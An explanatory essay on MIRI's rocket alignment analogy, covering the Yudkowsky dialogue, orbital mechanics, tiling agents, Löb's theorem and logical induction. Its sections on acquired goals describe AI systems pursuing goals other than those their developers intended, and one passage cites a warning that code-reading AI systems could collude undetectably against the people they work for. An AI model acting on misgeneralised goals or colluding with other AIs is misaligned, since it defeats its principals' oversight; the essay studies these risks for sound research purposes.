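# The rocket alignment analogy for foundational AI alignment research

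## The story, its origin and what each part stands for

The rocket alignment analogy compares the problem of making advanced artificial intelligence pursue the goals its makers intend with that of getting a rocket to the Moon in an imaginary world whose people have aircraft but no calculus or theory of gravity. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California. Nate Soares, who then ran the institute, used it in an essay at the end of 2015, *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had the idea, developed it at length in a dialogue, "The Rocket Alignment Problem", which MIRI published in 2018. Both men wanted to explain why a group worried about powerful AI worked on abstract mathematical puzzles that seemed to have little to do with any AI being built.

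### MIRI and the research it had to explain

During a fundraiser, MIRI (2016) described itself as a nonprofit doing basic research on smarter-than-human AI. It hoped to give other researchers a deeper and more formal understanding of such systems, so that they could design safe ones.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Soares treats the question of which goals they ought to intend as separate. Usage inside MIRI was looser, and the title of the institute's first research agenda, from 2014, refers to aligning machine intelligence "with human interests", which assumes a view of what the goals should be.

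That agenda also gave agent foundations its name. The term refers to MIRI's mathematical research on idealised reasoners and decision-makers, meant to supply the basic concepts that alignment needs. The research starts from a gap in the standard theory of rational action. A chess program can treat the board as a separate world and consider it from outside. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that theorists usually model rational agents in the same way, as standing apart from their surroundings, able to model them in full detail, and never having to reason about their own parts. A real machine is a physical object inside the world it acts on, so its model of that world has to fit inside the world and include the machine itself. Soares adds that the standard theory also assumes agents are logically omniscient, meaning that they already know every consequence of what they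 know, and no computer is like that. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* held that an aligned system has theoretical prerequisites beyond those of a misaligned one, and that people could start on them early.

Soares calls the kind of progress he hoped this work would bring "deconfusion". In a 2018 MIRI strategy update, he explains it as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". For example, at ten he was puzzled that eight plus infinity is still infinity, and wondered what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides. He says the best mathematicians of 1700 were no less confused. By twenty he was no longer confused, because later mathematicians, including Georg Cantor, had worked out coherent concepts that a student could learn. Soares cites Yudkowsky's dialogue in the update as an illustration of the same idea.

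### The dialogue

The opening line places the story in a neighbouring world "where science took a very different course". People there can fly aeroplanes, aim cannons and look at the Moon through telescopes, and they build rockets, which usually explode. Google and North Korea exist, but nobody has invented calculus or discovered the law of gravitation, and Alfonso, one of the two speakers, assumes that the Sun circles the Earth. The speakers cannot state this premise because they do not know what they are missing. Several early readers did not grasp it, and the hint in the opening line was added only after a reader warned that people would be lost without it.

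Soares states it and suggests how such a world could come about. Designing a working rocket without calculus would be extremely hard, but a civilisation with enough money and stubbornness might reach space by trial and error. Alternatively, permanent cloud might hide everything in its sky except the Sun and Moon. Its engineers could understand motion on the ground very well without knowing that the same laws hold in the sky.

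Alfonso begins with the worries in the press that someone might use spaceplanes to attack cities, or that malevolent spirits from the celestial realms might possess the craft and turn them on their engineers. He is sceptical, but he assumes that Beth's employer, the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, exists to address these dangers. Beth is instead worried that nobody knows where to point a rocket so that it reaches the Moon, or any other chosen place in the sky. It makes no difference to her whether Google, the US government or North Korea launches the rocket, because none of them would know how to aim it.

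Alfonso keeps translating what Beth says into problems he already knows, such as designing better fins for heavy winds or dealing with invisible barriers on the way up. He asks why they can't aim at the Moon, climb, and let the pilot adjust, and whether she can prove that this would fail. She cannot, because her group can calculate only for drastically simplified cases, with no atmosphere and rockets that fly in straight lines. Even in those cases, pointing the nose at the Moon does not look like a way to reach it, and she sees no reason why real-world complications should help.

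Alfonso then looks at the institute's daily work. He expected lunar telescopes and maps of landing sites, but finds people thinking about cannons. In the "tiling positions" problem, Beth's colleagues want to know how to fire a cannonball so that it keeps circling the Earth, returning each time to its starting position. To Alfonso this sounds like "Good Old-Fashioned Space Travel", Jules Verne's discredited idea of shooting capsules out of guns, and he concludes that Beth has not kept up with a century of aircraft design. Beth knows that no rocket will leave the Earth from a gun barrel. She uses cannons because mathematicians have been plotting the paths of cannonballs since the sixteenth century, so she can say exactly how a given shot ends up in the ground. But her colleagues cannot even prove that a rocket with realistic thrust and air friction will not fly round the Earth in a perfect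 square.

Beth's main argument is that anyone who could really plan a soft landing on the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy. Since nobody can solve it, nobody is close to planning a landing. Solving it might be a step towards becoming people who could. "Or maybe not!" she adds, since no one can tell in advance which questions will matter.

Alfonso finds the next project even stranger. The institute pays people to add up lots of tiny vectors, and he cannot imagine a future pilot getting into trouble because the vectors weren't small enough. Beth explains that her colleagues kept getting stuck when they tried to get from a changing acceleration to a changing position, so they named the obstacle "logical undiscreteness" and began to study it on its own. Their work is an early form of calculus. Alfonso dismisses it as philosophy, which he calls a stagnant quagmire. Beth partly agrees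 with him about philosophy, which is why the institute sticks to well-defined questions that are likely to have answers.

They then argue about precision. Alfonso suspects that the mathematicians want to calculate everything beforehand and never touch the controls. Beth has no such plan, since a real rocket needs steering and nobody can predict every gust of wind. She wants enough precision for one person to say that a design does one thing in a given situation, for another to show that it does something else, and for the first to admit it. People who come to her with an enormous flowchart of gears and rudders can answer every criticism with "Oh, my rocket won't do that". Theorems do not reassure her either. She puts the present odds of a successful landing at roughly zero, allowing only that nothing should be called strictly impossible, so she is not trying to raise them from 99 per cent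 to 100.

Alfonso also suggests aiming at where the Moon will be when the craft arrives, and adding fins so that the path curves. When Beth asks him to sketch the path, he says, "It goes from the Earth to the Moon." She asks for more detail, and he declines because wind varies, fuel is limited and the pilot will steer back if the craft drifts. She mentions, without explaining, that fins may stop working high up, so that a pilot could refine a good course but not rescue a bad one. In her view, an idea that merely might work has about a 0 per cent chance of reaching the Moon, while one that looks thoroughly understood might deserve 85 per cent in good conditions. Alfonso thinks this sounds a bit paranoid. The dialogue ends soon afterwards, with Beth still defending her standard and Alfonso unpersuaded.

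### From draft to publication

The idea was Yudkowsky's, and Soares thanks him for it at the end of the essay. The essay began as an attempt to turn an early draft of the dialogue into ordinary prose, so the dialogue is older, even though the essay came out nearly three years earlier.

The essay was published at the end of 2015. The copy on LessWrong, a discussion forum that many MIRI researchers use, includes a notice that the institute's winter fundraiser ends "tonight (31 Dec 15)". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, dated its repost 2 January 2016, and a newsletter that MIRI (2016) posted the next day lists the piece as new. Soares, or someone else at MIRI, later changed the premise. One LessWrong reader quoted an earlier wording in which people had achieved "jet-propelled flight", and objected that rockets have existed since at least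 the tenth century. The current text has "heavier-than-air flight", which fits the story better.

Yudkowsky's own version stayed unfinished for a while. A comment under the LessWrong copy links to an "incomplete short story" by him that considerably extends the analogy, on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles on mathematics and AI. Arbital's *AI alignment* index page lists "The rocket alignment problem" and describes it as people talking about space travel the way they talk about AI. This may well be the draft behind Soares's essay, but the index is undated. In about 2016 Yudkowsky also made similar points in a comment on the blog Slate Star Codex, but it is unclear whether the Arbital page came before or after that comment.

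The finished dialogue was public by 4 October 2018, the date of a LessWrong comment on it that links back to Soares's essay. According to its first line, the dialogue builds on Yudkowsky's talk "AI Alignment: Why It's Hard, and Where to Start". MIRI announced the text and video of that talk around the end of 2016, a year after Soares's essay, so the talk cannot be where the analogy came from.

### Soares's division of a Moon mission

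The essay describes the other work that a Moon mission needs, which the dialogue mostly leaves out. Building a rocket that climbs without exploding corresponds to AI capabilities research, which makes systems more powerful. Soares distinguishes three kinds of safety work.

Safety engineering keeps the vehicle and its crew intact. For rockets, it covers escape systems, life support and materials with a wide margin of strength. For AI, Soares lists making software easier for people to inspect, making systems fail gracefully when given hostile inputs, and building early warning systems for operators. He thinks this work is inseparable from ordinary engineering.

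Target selection means choosing where on the Moon to land. In AI, it stands for the question of what people should use a powerful system for, which Soares leaves largely to moral philosophers, psychologists and the future.

In the analogy, plotting a rocket's path from one celestial body to another stands for alignment theory, the work of finding out how to direct a very capable AI system at any target at all. Soares's benchmark imagines that you have an immensely powerful computer, an internet connection, an automated factory and plenty of money. If you could program the computer to reliably pursue even one simple goal, such as producing as much diamond as possible, you would have done a large share of the alignment work. The goal is deliberately not one that is valuable to humanity, because the benchmark tests whether anyone can direct the system at a chosen goal.

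Towards the end, Soares adds strategy research, his name for the diplomacy and game theory that keep a space race from starting a war. He classes research on looking inside AI systems as safety engineering, though today it is often called alignment research.

### What stands for what

Soares explains much of the analogy. The speakers in Yudkowsky's dialogue never mention AI, so readers have to work out for themselves what each part stands for, though some of the names make the parallel fairly obvious.

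| In the story | In AI | Stated or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute | MIRI | Inferred from the initials, which Beth also uses |
| Reaching escape velocity | Making AI systems powerful | Stated by Soares |
| The edge of space | The boundary between narrow and general AI | Stated by Soares |
| Pointing the nose at the Moon | Giving a system the obvious objective and expecting it to pursue the intended goal | Inferred; Soares compares only aiming in general |
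| Steering fins | Methods of correction that work on present systems and might fail on much more capable ones | Inferred |
| The cannonball that circles the Earth ("tiling positions") | Tiling agents: how an agent can trust successors that reason as it does, and so pass its goals on | Inferred from the name; Soares compares the cannonball to MIRI's questions in general |
| "Logical undiscreteness" and the tiny vectors | Logical uncertainty: uncertainty about mathematical facts that more computation would settle | Inferred from the name; Soares states the link between calculus and logical uncertainty |
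| A perfectly spherical Earth with no air | Toy models that leave out most of reality | Stated by Soares |
| Hitting the Moon if fuel and winds were no concern | The diamond-making computer | Stated by Soares |
| Good Old-Fashioned Space Travel | "Good Old-Fashioned AI", the older approach built on hand-written symbols and rules | Inferred from the phrase |
| Malevolent celestial spirits | Popular stories of AI that turns evil | Inferred |

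The link between the story's tiling and tiling agents theory is about as safe as an inference can be. Arbital's one-line definition of the theory compares self-copying agents to repeating tiles on a tessellated plane, and Beth uses nearly the same simile for her cannonball. The match is mostly in the name, though, because an orbit repeats a position, while a tiling agent has to preserve its goals through a series of successors.

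The fins are harder to match to Soares's essay. Soares says that careful aiming would not be enough "even if you trust your pilots to make course corrections", but his reason is that somebody still has to plot a trajectory. Beth claims that the controls themselves stop responding, which Soares never does, and she breaks off before giving a reason. The essay also contains nothing like her estimate of a roughly 0 per cent chance for ideas that fall short of full understanding. Soares writes that a civilisation "may need" better celestial mechanics before it attempts a landing, and that MIRI's approach is one among several, as a space elevator might be an alternative to a rocket.

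## Why a rocket pointed at the Moon misses it

Beth never tells Alfonso why a rocket pointed at the Moon would miss, because nobody in her world knows. In the real world, the explanation starts with the cannonball problem her colleagues are studying.

### The cannonball

Isaac Newton imagined a cannon on top of a very high mountain, firing horizontally with no air resistance. A slow ball curves down and lands nearby. A faster ball lands further away, and because the Earth is round, the ground has dropped a little beneath it by then. Any ball falls about 4.9 metres in its first second. Over a distance of 7.9 km, the Earth's surface also curves 4.9 metres below a horizontal line. So a ball that travels 7.9 km every second is in orbit, because it keeps falling without getting any closer to the ground.

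The speed for a circular orbit is v = √(GM/r), where G is the gravitational constant, M the mass of the Earth and r the distance from the Earth's centre. *It Is Rocket Science Part III* (Finegan, 2026) calculates that a spacecraft 300 km up needs 7.73 km/s. At the Moon's distance of 384,400 km, the formula gives 1.02 km/s, the Moon's actual speed, so the Moon stays up for the same reason as the cannonball. Using the Sun's mass and the Earth's distance from it gives about 30 km/s. This explains why the Earth doesn't fall into the Sun, a question Beth uses to show how little her world understands. Multiplying the circular speed by √2 gives the escape speed, at which a ball never comes back. At the Earth's surface, the escape speed is 11.2 km/s.

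### Aiming at the Moon, and ahead of it

Suppose a rocket launches pointed straight at the Moon and takes three days to cover the distance. In that time the Moon travels about 265,000 km, or 76 times its own width. It moves by its own width in just under an hour, so even a much faster rocket would miss.

Alfonso's remedy is to aim at where the Moon will be, which requires knowing how long the flight takes. The simplest case is a shot straight up at 11.2 km/s from an Earth with no air and no spin. Gravity weakens with the square of the distance, so the ball takes about 49 hours to arrive, and the Moon moves 181,000 km in that time. If the ball kept its speed, it would arrive in 9.4 hours, and the Moon would have moved only about 35,000 km. A gunner who aimed on that assumption would miss by nearly 150,000 km. If gravity were as strong all the way up as it is on the ground, as an experienced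 gunner would probably assume, the ball would stop after 6,400 km and fall back.

A ball fired straight up travels in a straight line, but gravity bends the path of anything that also moves sideways, and a spacecraft in low orbit moves sideways at 7.7 km/s. Suppose its pilot waits until the Moon's future position is directly overhead, points the nose at it, and burns enough fuel to add 3.1 km/s. The ship keeps its sideways speed, so it climbs at a slant to an altitude of about 4,800 km, then curves back down and hits the Earth.

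### The transfer orbit

The ship can reach the Moon with the same 3.1 km/s if the pilot adds it along the direction of travel, which is horizontal. The extra speed stretches the circular orbit into an ellipse, whose low point is where the engine fired and whose high point is on the far side of the Earth. For an ellipse, the formula becomes v = √(GM(2/r − 1/a)), where a is half the ellipse's long axis. Finegan finds that the ship must leave low orbit at 10,838 m/s, 3,108 m/s more than it already has, to put the high point at the Moon's distance. In his simulation, which uses slightly more speed and takes about three days, the engine has to fire when the Moon is about 134° ahead of the ship. If it fires too early or too late, the ship misses and comes back towards the Earth.

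The Apollo missions flew nearly this path. According to Wheeler's *Apollo lunar landing launch window*, the engine always started within a few degrees of the point on the opposite side of the Earth from where the Moon would be when the spacecraft arrived, and it pushed roughly along the direction of travel. So the nose pointed at about a right angle to the line from the Earth to the destination. *Day 1* (Woods, O'Brien and Smeaton, 2002) describes Apollo 8 just after its burn as still close to the Earth and apparently moving horizontally. The planners also had to allow for the Moon's gravity, which shifted the low point of the path by about 8°.

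### Adding up the tiny vectors

Once the engine stops, the ship coasts, and Earth's pull slows it at a rate that keeps changing with its distance from Earth. Beth's institute is stuck on this problem. *Views from the CM and LM During the Flight of Apollo 11* (Lunde, 1969) gives NASA's planned speeds and distances for each hour of the flight, which a reader can use to try the calculation.

Twenty hours after launch, the plan has Apollo 11 at 169,900 km from the Earth's centre, moving at 1,791 m/s. The Earth's pull at that distance, GM/r², is 0.0138 m/s². A crude estimate of the ship's position ten hours later uses a single step. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, so the ship covers 1,791 × 36,000 metres, or about 64,500 km, and loses 0.0138 × 36,000, or 497 m/s. This puts the ship too far out, because it was slowing down the whole time. Two steps of five hours are more accurate, since the second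 step starts from the new speed and uses the weaker pull at the new distance, and shorter steps improve the estimate further.

| Length of each step | Distance after ten hours | Speed after ten hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 234,400 km | 1,294 m/s |
| 5 hours | 229,900 km | 1,367 m/s |
| 1 hour | 227,600 km | 1,413 m/s |
| Limit as the steps shrink to nothing | 227,100 km | 1,423 m/s |
| NASA's plan | 225,800 km | 1,432 m/s |

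The answers change less and less as they approach a limit, which calculus lets us find. The remaining gap of about 1,300 km comes mostly from treating the ship as moving straight outwards, when it still has a little sideways speed. On the real flight, NASA announced a speed of 1,718 m/s at 173,875 km from the Earth. The law of gravity, applied to the planned figures for hour 20, gives 1,714 m/s at that distance.

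Beth's world lacks both the calculus needed to do the sum and the knowledge of how strong the pull is at each distance, which determines what to add.

### Getting there without the theory

One reader of the dialogue objected that a ship already in orbit can reach the Moon by pointing at it as it rises over the horizon. Players of Kerbal Space Program, a spaceflight game, do something similar, and Punk (2012), in *Orbital burn timings*, asked on the game's forum whether this was a coincidence. The answers explain why it works. The ship's ellipse is about half as wide as the Moon's orbit, so by Kepler's third law, which relates an orbit's size to its period, the ship takes a little under a fifth of a month to reach its high point. In that time the Moon moves about 64°, however far away it is, so the engine should fire when the Moon is about 115° ahead. Seen from 300 km up, the Moon rises when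 it is about 106° ahead, only about two minutes after the right moment to burn. A pilot who waits for moonrise and then burns straight ahead passes within roughly 56,000 km of the Moon, near enough for its gravity to take hold.

For a ship in low Earth orbit, pointing the nose directly at the rising Moon works slightly worse than burning horizontally, because the horizon lies 17° below the horizontal. A burn of 3.1 km/s would take the ship less than halfway to the Moon, though about 100 m/s more would make up for it. Burning at moonrise is also badly timed for a fast three-day flight.

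I think this objection is partly right, and it counts against Beth's estimate of roughly 0 per cent, at least for getting near the Moon. Someone with no theory could find the moonrise rule by chance. But the rule works only from a low orbit around the Earth, and anyone who can put a ship there has already solved the cannonball problem in practice, even if they haven't worked out the theory. One player called it a "brute-force-and-massive-ignorance piloting method". The rule doesn't work for other journeys, and a soft landing takes much more than getting near the Moon.

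Another reader proposed skipping the theory of gravity and fitting a curve to flight data. Enough flights would show roughly how the rocket's thrust is related to the Moon's position, and approximate models are often good enough. Kepler set a precedent by fitting curves to observations to find the shapes of the planets' orbits, decades before Newton explained them.

Lunde's figures allow a rough test of curve-fitting. A parabola drawn through the planned distances at 10, 15 and 20 hours predicts that the ship will turn back after about 43 hours, and by hour 60 it is off by about 143,000 km. A power curve fitted to the distances at 10 and 20 hours does better, with an error of about 27,000 km. A calculation from the law of gravity, using only the data for hour 20, comes within about 2,300 km. Curve-fitting would do far better with records of ships that had already reached the Moon, because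 it would then be interpolating between known points rather than extrapolating beyond them. So the proposal depends on how many failed flights a civilisation can tolerate, and on whether each new flight resembles the old ones.

### The goal a system acquires

The matching claim about AI is that a system may end up with a goal that differs from the objective its developers trained it on. Soares makes this claim in a talk at Google, which MIRI published as *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*.

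Soares first discusses a simpler failure, in which people write down the wrong objective. In the film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. Soares imagines the broom as a program that scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The score leaves out everything else Mickey cares about, such as not flooding the workshop. The broom also has no reason to stop, because one more bucket always makes it slightly more likely that the cauldron is full.

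A better-written score would fix some of that, but not the other problem, which Soares illustrates with evolution. He describes natural selection, the only process known to have produced a general intelligence, as selecting brains strictly for one simple thing, genetic fitness. Humans nevertheless ended up wanting love, justice, beauty, fun and good food, which went along with having surviving children on the ancestral savanna. People came to value these things for their own sake, and they use birth control even though it works against genetic fitness.

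Soares expects the same from gradient descent, the standard way of training AI, which adjusts a system's internal numbers in small steps so that it scores better. The resulting system's goal could closely match the developers' objective during training but depart sharply from it in new surroundings, or when the system has many more options. He adds that a system has a reason to correct false beliefs about the world, because they make it do badly by its own standards, but has no such reason to correct a wrong goal, because it can pursue that goal and do well by those standards.

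The evolution example shows that such a gap can open, but it is a single case and gives little evidence about how wide the gap will be in a machine. Developers can at least try to look inside a system, notice that it is acquiring the wrong goal, and retrain it, which evolution could not do when brains were acquiring a taste for sugar. Soares predicts divergence on the condition that people treat a system's inner workings as a black box, and he thinks the most important part of the work is being able to check its internal goals.

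### How much a small error matters

A rocket burn 1 per cent too weak leaves the ship about 97,000 km short of the Moon's orbit, a quarter of the whole distance. Wheeler notes that to take a crew round the Moon and safely home without another burn, a speed change of about 10,000 feet per second had to be accurate to 0.1 feet per second. The Saturn V's guidance was not that accurate, so crews made small corrections on the way.

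Quintin Pope, in *My objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, thinks that machine learning does not resemble fields such as rocket science, and that Yudkowsky leans on them too much. He considers raising children a better comparison for training. A critic on LessWrong argued that a model usually works fine if you double its size or its training data, whereas a rocket with its fuel tanks doubled would explode. The critic added that engineers can often swap out parts of an AI system without breaking it.

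The reply on LessWrong was that the analogy concerns aiming, while the critic was talking about power. It argued that a rocket would not reach the Moon if the thrust of a manoeuvre or the angle of flight were doubled. A ship that doubled its 3.1 km/s burn would indeed escape the Earth.

The reply is fair to the dialogue, but less fair to how MIRI has used rockets elsewhere. In the Google talk, Soares says that alignment is hard for the same reason that rocket engineering is harder than aeroplane engineering: rockets are under more stress, and small failures are more likely to destroy them. The doubled model is a good counterexample to that use of rockets, but it tells us much less about aim. When engineers say that a bigger model works fine, they usually mean that it scores well on the objective they trained it on, and Soares expects that too. He worries about what happens when a model scores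 well in training but doesn't pursue the intended goal. To test that, you would change what a system learns from, rather than how much, and measure how far its goals moved. Neither side of the LessWrong exchange offered such a measurement.

### How big the target is

The Moon covers only about one part in 200,000 of the whole sky, so nobody hits it by default. Some supporters of the analogy think an AI is similarly unlikely to end up with good goals by default, because they are a small target among all the goals it could have. The LessWrong critic disagrees, and considers AI values robust enough to make alignment an easier target than the Moon.

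The argument from the Moon's small size in the sky works for a rocket fired in a random direction, but developers do not choose goals at random. Every step of training pushes the system towards better behaviour on the examples it sees. The Moon is also a bigger target than it looks, because its gravity pulls ships in. Its radius is only 1,737 km, but a ship arriving on a slow transfer orbit hits the surface even if it would otherwise have passed 5,000 km from the centre. The Moon's size doesn't show whether good goals have any comparable pull, which is a large part of what the two sides disagree about.

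Soares quotes a better argument for a small target from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook. Russell argues that if a system optimises a function of many variables but its objective includes only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those, the result may be very bad. If Russell is right, a goal that is almost correct can still lead to disaster.

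How often that happens depends on how hard the system pursues its goal. A system that stops at a reasonable result may leave the variables left out of its goal roughly unchanged. But a modest goal doesn't guarantee that the system will stop. Mickey's broom only has to fill one cauldron, yet it keeps fetching water to make sure the cauldron is full. Soares lists how to write "don't try too hard" into a system's goals as an open research question.

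## The toy problems behind the cannonball and the tiny vectors

The cannonball that circles the Earth stands for tiling agents, and the tiny vectors stand for logical uncertainty, two problems that MIRI was working on. Both are toy problems, meaning deliberately simplified problems that people study for the concepts a solution would reveal.

### Trusting a smarter successor

MIRI doubted that people would write a superintelligent program directly. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, thought it likelier that people would build a generally intelligent system, which would then design a smarter one or rewrite itself. The safety of the result would depend on how well the first system had reasoned about its successor.

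The first system cannot work out everything the successor will do. If it could, the successor would not be any smarter. So it needs a general argument that covers actions it cannot foresee. Soares and Fallenstein give a military example. Existing techniques could ensure that a smart drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but checking an artificial general that has to run an entire war would be a different problem, because a general has far more freedom to come up with strategies nobody expected.

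Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) formalized this in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, with help from Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano at a MIRI workshop in November 2012. They call an agent tiling if its decision procedure approves building very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats.

The agents in the simplest version of the problem act only on formal proofs. Soares and Fallenstein defend this as a starting point, though nobody expects a real AI to always work this way. People often turn to formal logic when they need extremely high reliability, as in autopilot software, and a careful AI might do the same before making a dangerous change to itself.

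### How Löb's theorem blocks the proof

Let T be a standard theory such as Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. Because programs and proofs can be coded as numbers, T can express statements about programs and about what T itself proves. An agent, A, takes an action only after finding a proof in T that the action is safe. A is deciding whether to build another agent, B, which also uses T and follows the same rule. The notation □φ means "T proves φ".

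1. Building B is an action, so A needs a proof in T that whatever B does will be safe.
2. A can read B's program and show that B never acts without a proof. So T proves that if B takes an action b, then □(b is safe).
3. To finish, A has to get from "T proves that b is safe" to "b is safe". In symbols, it needs □(b is safe) → b is safe.
4. A cannot foresee which actions B will choose, so it needs this for every b that B might take.
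5. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, applies to statements of exactly this form. If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ itself.

So T proves the statement in step 3 for a given action only if T already proves that the action is safe. If T proved the statement for every action, it would prove that every action is safe, including the disastrous ones, and its safety proofs would be useless.

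The theorem is surprising because anyone who relies on T seems to accept already that "if T proves it, then it is true". The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that no consistent theory of this strength can prove its own consistency. Suppose that T proves □φ → φ, and let T' be T with the added assumption that φ is false. Then T' proves that T does not prove φ. But T fails to prove φ exactly when T' is consistent, so T' proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, T' must be inconsistent. Assuming that φ is false therefore leads to a contradiction in T, so T proves φ.

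A partial solution is to give A a stronger theory than B's, consisting of T plus an axiom that T's proofs about safety are correct. A can then approve B, but B, which has only T, cannot approve a successor that also uses T. Ten generations would need ten such axioms, with each generation holding one fewer than its parent. The agents can therefore pass on their goals only a fixed number of times, whereas a tiling should continue forever.

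The obstacle makes A overcautious rather than dangerous, because A refuses to build B. But developers who want a more capable AI would have little use for one that can never improve itself, so the worry is that they would be tempted to replace proof with a looser standard. The toy problem shows that they lack a theory of which looser standards are good enough.

Löb's theorem is also useful. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version for agents with limited memory and processing speed. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) applies the theorem to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would do better if both cooperated. A program called DupocBot searches for a proof, up to a certain length, that its opponent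 will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. When it plays a copy of itself, a short enough proof that the program cooperates would lead it to cooperate. That is a statement of the form □φ → φ, which is provable here because the program's code makes it true. Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists, as long as the search limit is large enough, so both copies cooperate. *Math for AI safety* (2026) includes a warning that AI systems able to read each other's code could collude against the people they work for, in ways those people could neither match nor detect.

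### Being unsure of a calculation

Soares and Fallenstein introduce logical uncertainty with a closed box that has one hole at the top and two at the bottom. Inside, an elaborate machine takes a ball and drops it out of one of the lower holes. You might not know which hole because you don't know which machine is in the box. Standard probability theory handles that well. But you might also have the machine's complete plans and still not know, because tracing the ball's path would take too long. Standard theory can't represent this uncertainty, because it treats anyone who knows the plans as knowing the result.

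*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) uses the 87,653rd digit of pi to show where the problem arises. By the laws of probability, if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, since both can be proved in arithmetic, so anyone who obeys these laws must be as sure of the digit as they are that 1 + 1 = 2. A sensible person who has not done the calculation would give 7 a probability of 10 per cent, which is a mistake under the theory.

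The usual argument for the laws of probability does not help. If your probabilities break the laws, a bookmaker can offer you a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that you will accept and are certain to lose money on. But a bookmaker who has calculated the digit can do this to anyone who hasn't. To be safe from every possible bookmaker, you would have to know all of mathematics. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950.

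### Prices that no trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues keep the bookmaker but limit how much he can compute. They treat a reasoner's probability for a sentence as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner sets new prices every day while a slow process lists theorems. By day n, for instance, the process might have listed every sentence that Peano arithmetic proves in at most n characters.

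A trader is a program that places buy and sell orders each day based on the prices. It must compute its orders for day n in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. To value the trader's shares, Garrabrant and colleagues consider every assignment of true and false to the sentences that is consistent with the theorems so far. The trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its losses stay within a fixed limit. The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market, and a reasoner whose prices meet it is a logical inductor.

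For example, suppose that on day n the reasoner has to price the sentence "the digit of pi in position 10ⁿ is a 7". The positions soon get so large that no known method could find the digit in the time a trader has. If the reasoner always charges 30 cents, a simple program can sell one share a day. Assuming that the digits are as evenly spread as they appear to be, about one sentence in ten is true and costs the program $1. It makes 20 cents a share on average, or about $200 on a thousand shares. An early run of 7s could bankrupt it, so it starts with tiny stakes and raises them only as earlier bets pay off. This lets it win without limit while risking a limited amount, so the price of 30 cents fails the criterion. If the price were always 5 cents, a program could make money by buying instead. The price therefore has to settle towards 10 cents, the common-sense answer given at the start.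 Once a proof establishes a particular digit, the price of that sentence moves to $1 or $0.

The criterion also has to work for sentences about the market itself. Suppose a sentence is true if and only if its own price is below 50 cents. Below 50 cents it is worth $1, and at 50 cents or above it is worth nothing, so a trader who could switch instantly from buying to selling would win at any price. Garrabrant and colleagues rule this out by requiring each trader's orders to change smoothly as prices change. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between. Their algorithm uses this fact each day, when it combines a growing list of traders into one and looks for prices at which the combined trader has nothing to gain.

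They had collected 17 properties that earlier writers wanted from a good reasoner. They designed the algorithm to have just two, being computable and hard to exploit, and proved that ten more followed. One of the ten is that a logical inductor learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes this as strong trust in its own reasoning process, which a reasoner limited to formal proof cannot have.

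Some of the missing properties are impossible for any algorithm to provide. For example, no computable method can both become certain of a general law as it sees more and more examples and be logically consistent in the limit. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) finds similar obstacles to assigning a complete and consistent set of probabilities to the sentences of arithmetic. In an influential framework from 1982, no formula of arithmetic can define such probabilities. Under the most natural weaker rules, a formula can define them, but no program can compute them. Logical induction avoids the problem because its prices on any given day are computable but somewhat inconsistent, and they become fully consistent only in a limit that no computer reaches.

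Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm wastes computing power, has no way to direct its computation toward particular questions, and has guarantees that may take an extremely long time to apply. They call it theoretically interesting but "ultimately impractical".

### Why MIRI wanted the theory

Soares accepts the AI equivalent of Alfonso's complaint about the tiny vectors. In the rocket essay, he writes that nobody at MIRI pictures any particular system failing catastrophically because it mishandles logical uncertainty. A system that cannot reason about mathematics might be fairly useless, but it is hard to see how it would become dangerous.

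His reason is that the people who study such systems lack a theory that describes them. The best theories of rational agents assume logical omniscience, which no real machine will ever have. Yet a developer who wants to show that a design will pursue its intended goal has to reason with those theories. Soares compares this to plotting a route to the Moon with tools that allow only straight lines. Even if the pilot does everything right, the planned course doesn't lead to the Moon. Soares also says that work on many other alignment problems cannot advance until someone has a model of a reasoner with limited powers of deduction.

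Soares and Fallenstein support the same point with a comparison to chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves and replies. No computer can search the full tree, but the description defines what a chess program's shortcuts are approximating, which gives people a way to judge those shortcuts. Logical induction is a similar ideal that nobody would run in practice.

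This is a good argument for having some theory of limited reasoners but a weaker one for this particular theory, as Soares and Fallenstein admit. They say it isn't clear how far assigning probabilities to logical sentences captures the reasoning a realistic agent would do. They chose their problems partly because the problems were concrete enough to make progress on right away, which is a sensible way to pick problems but doesn't make them relevant.

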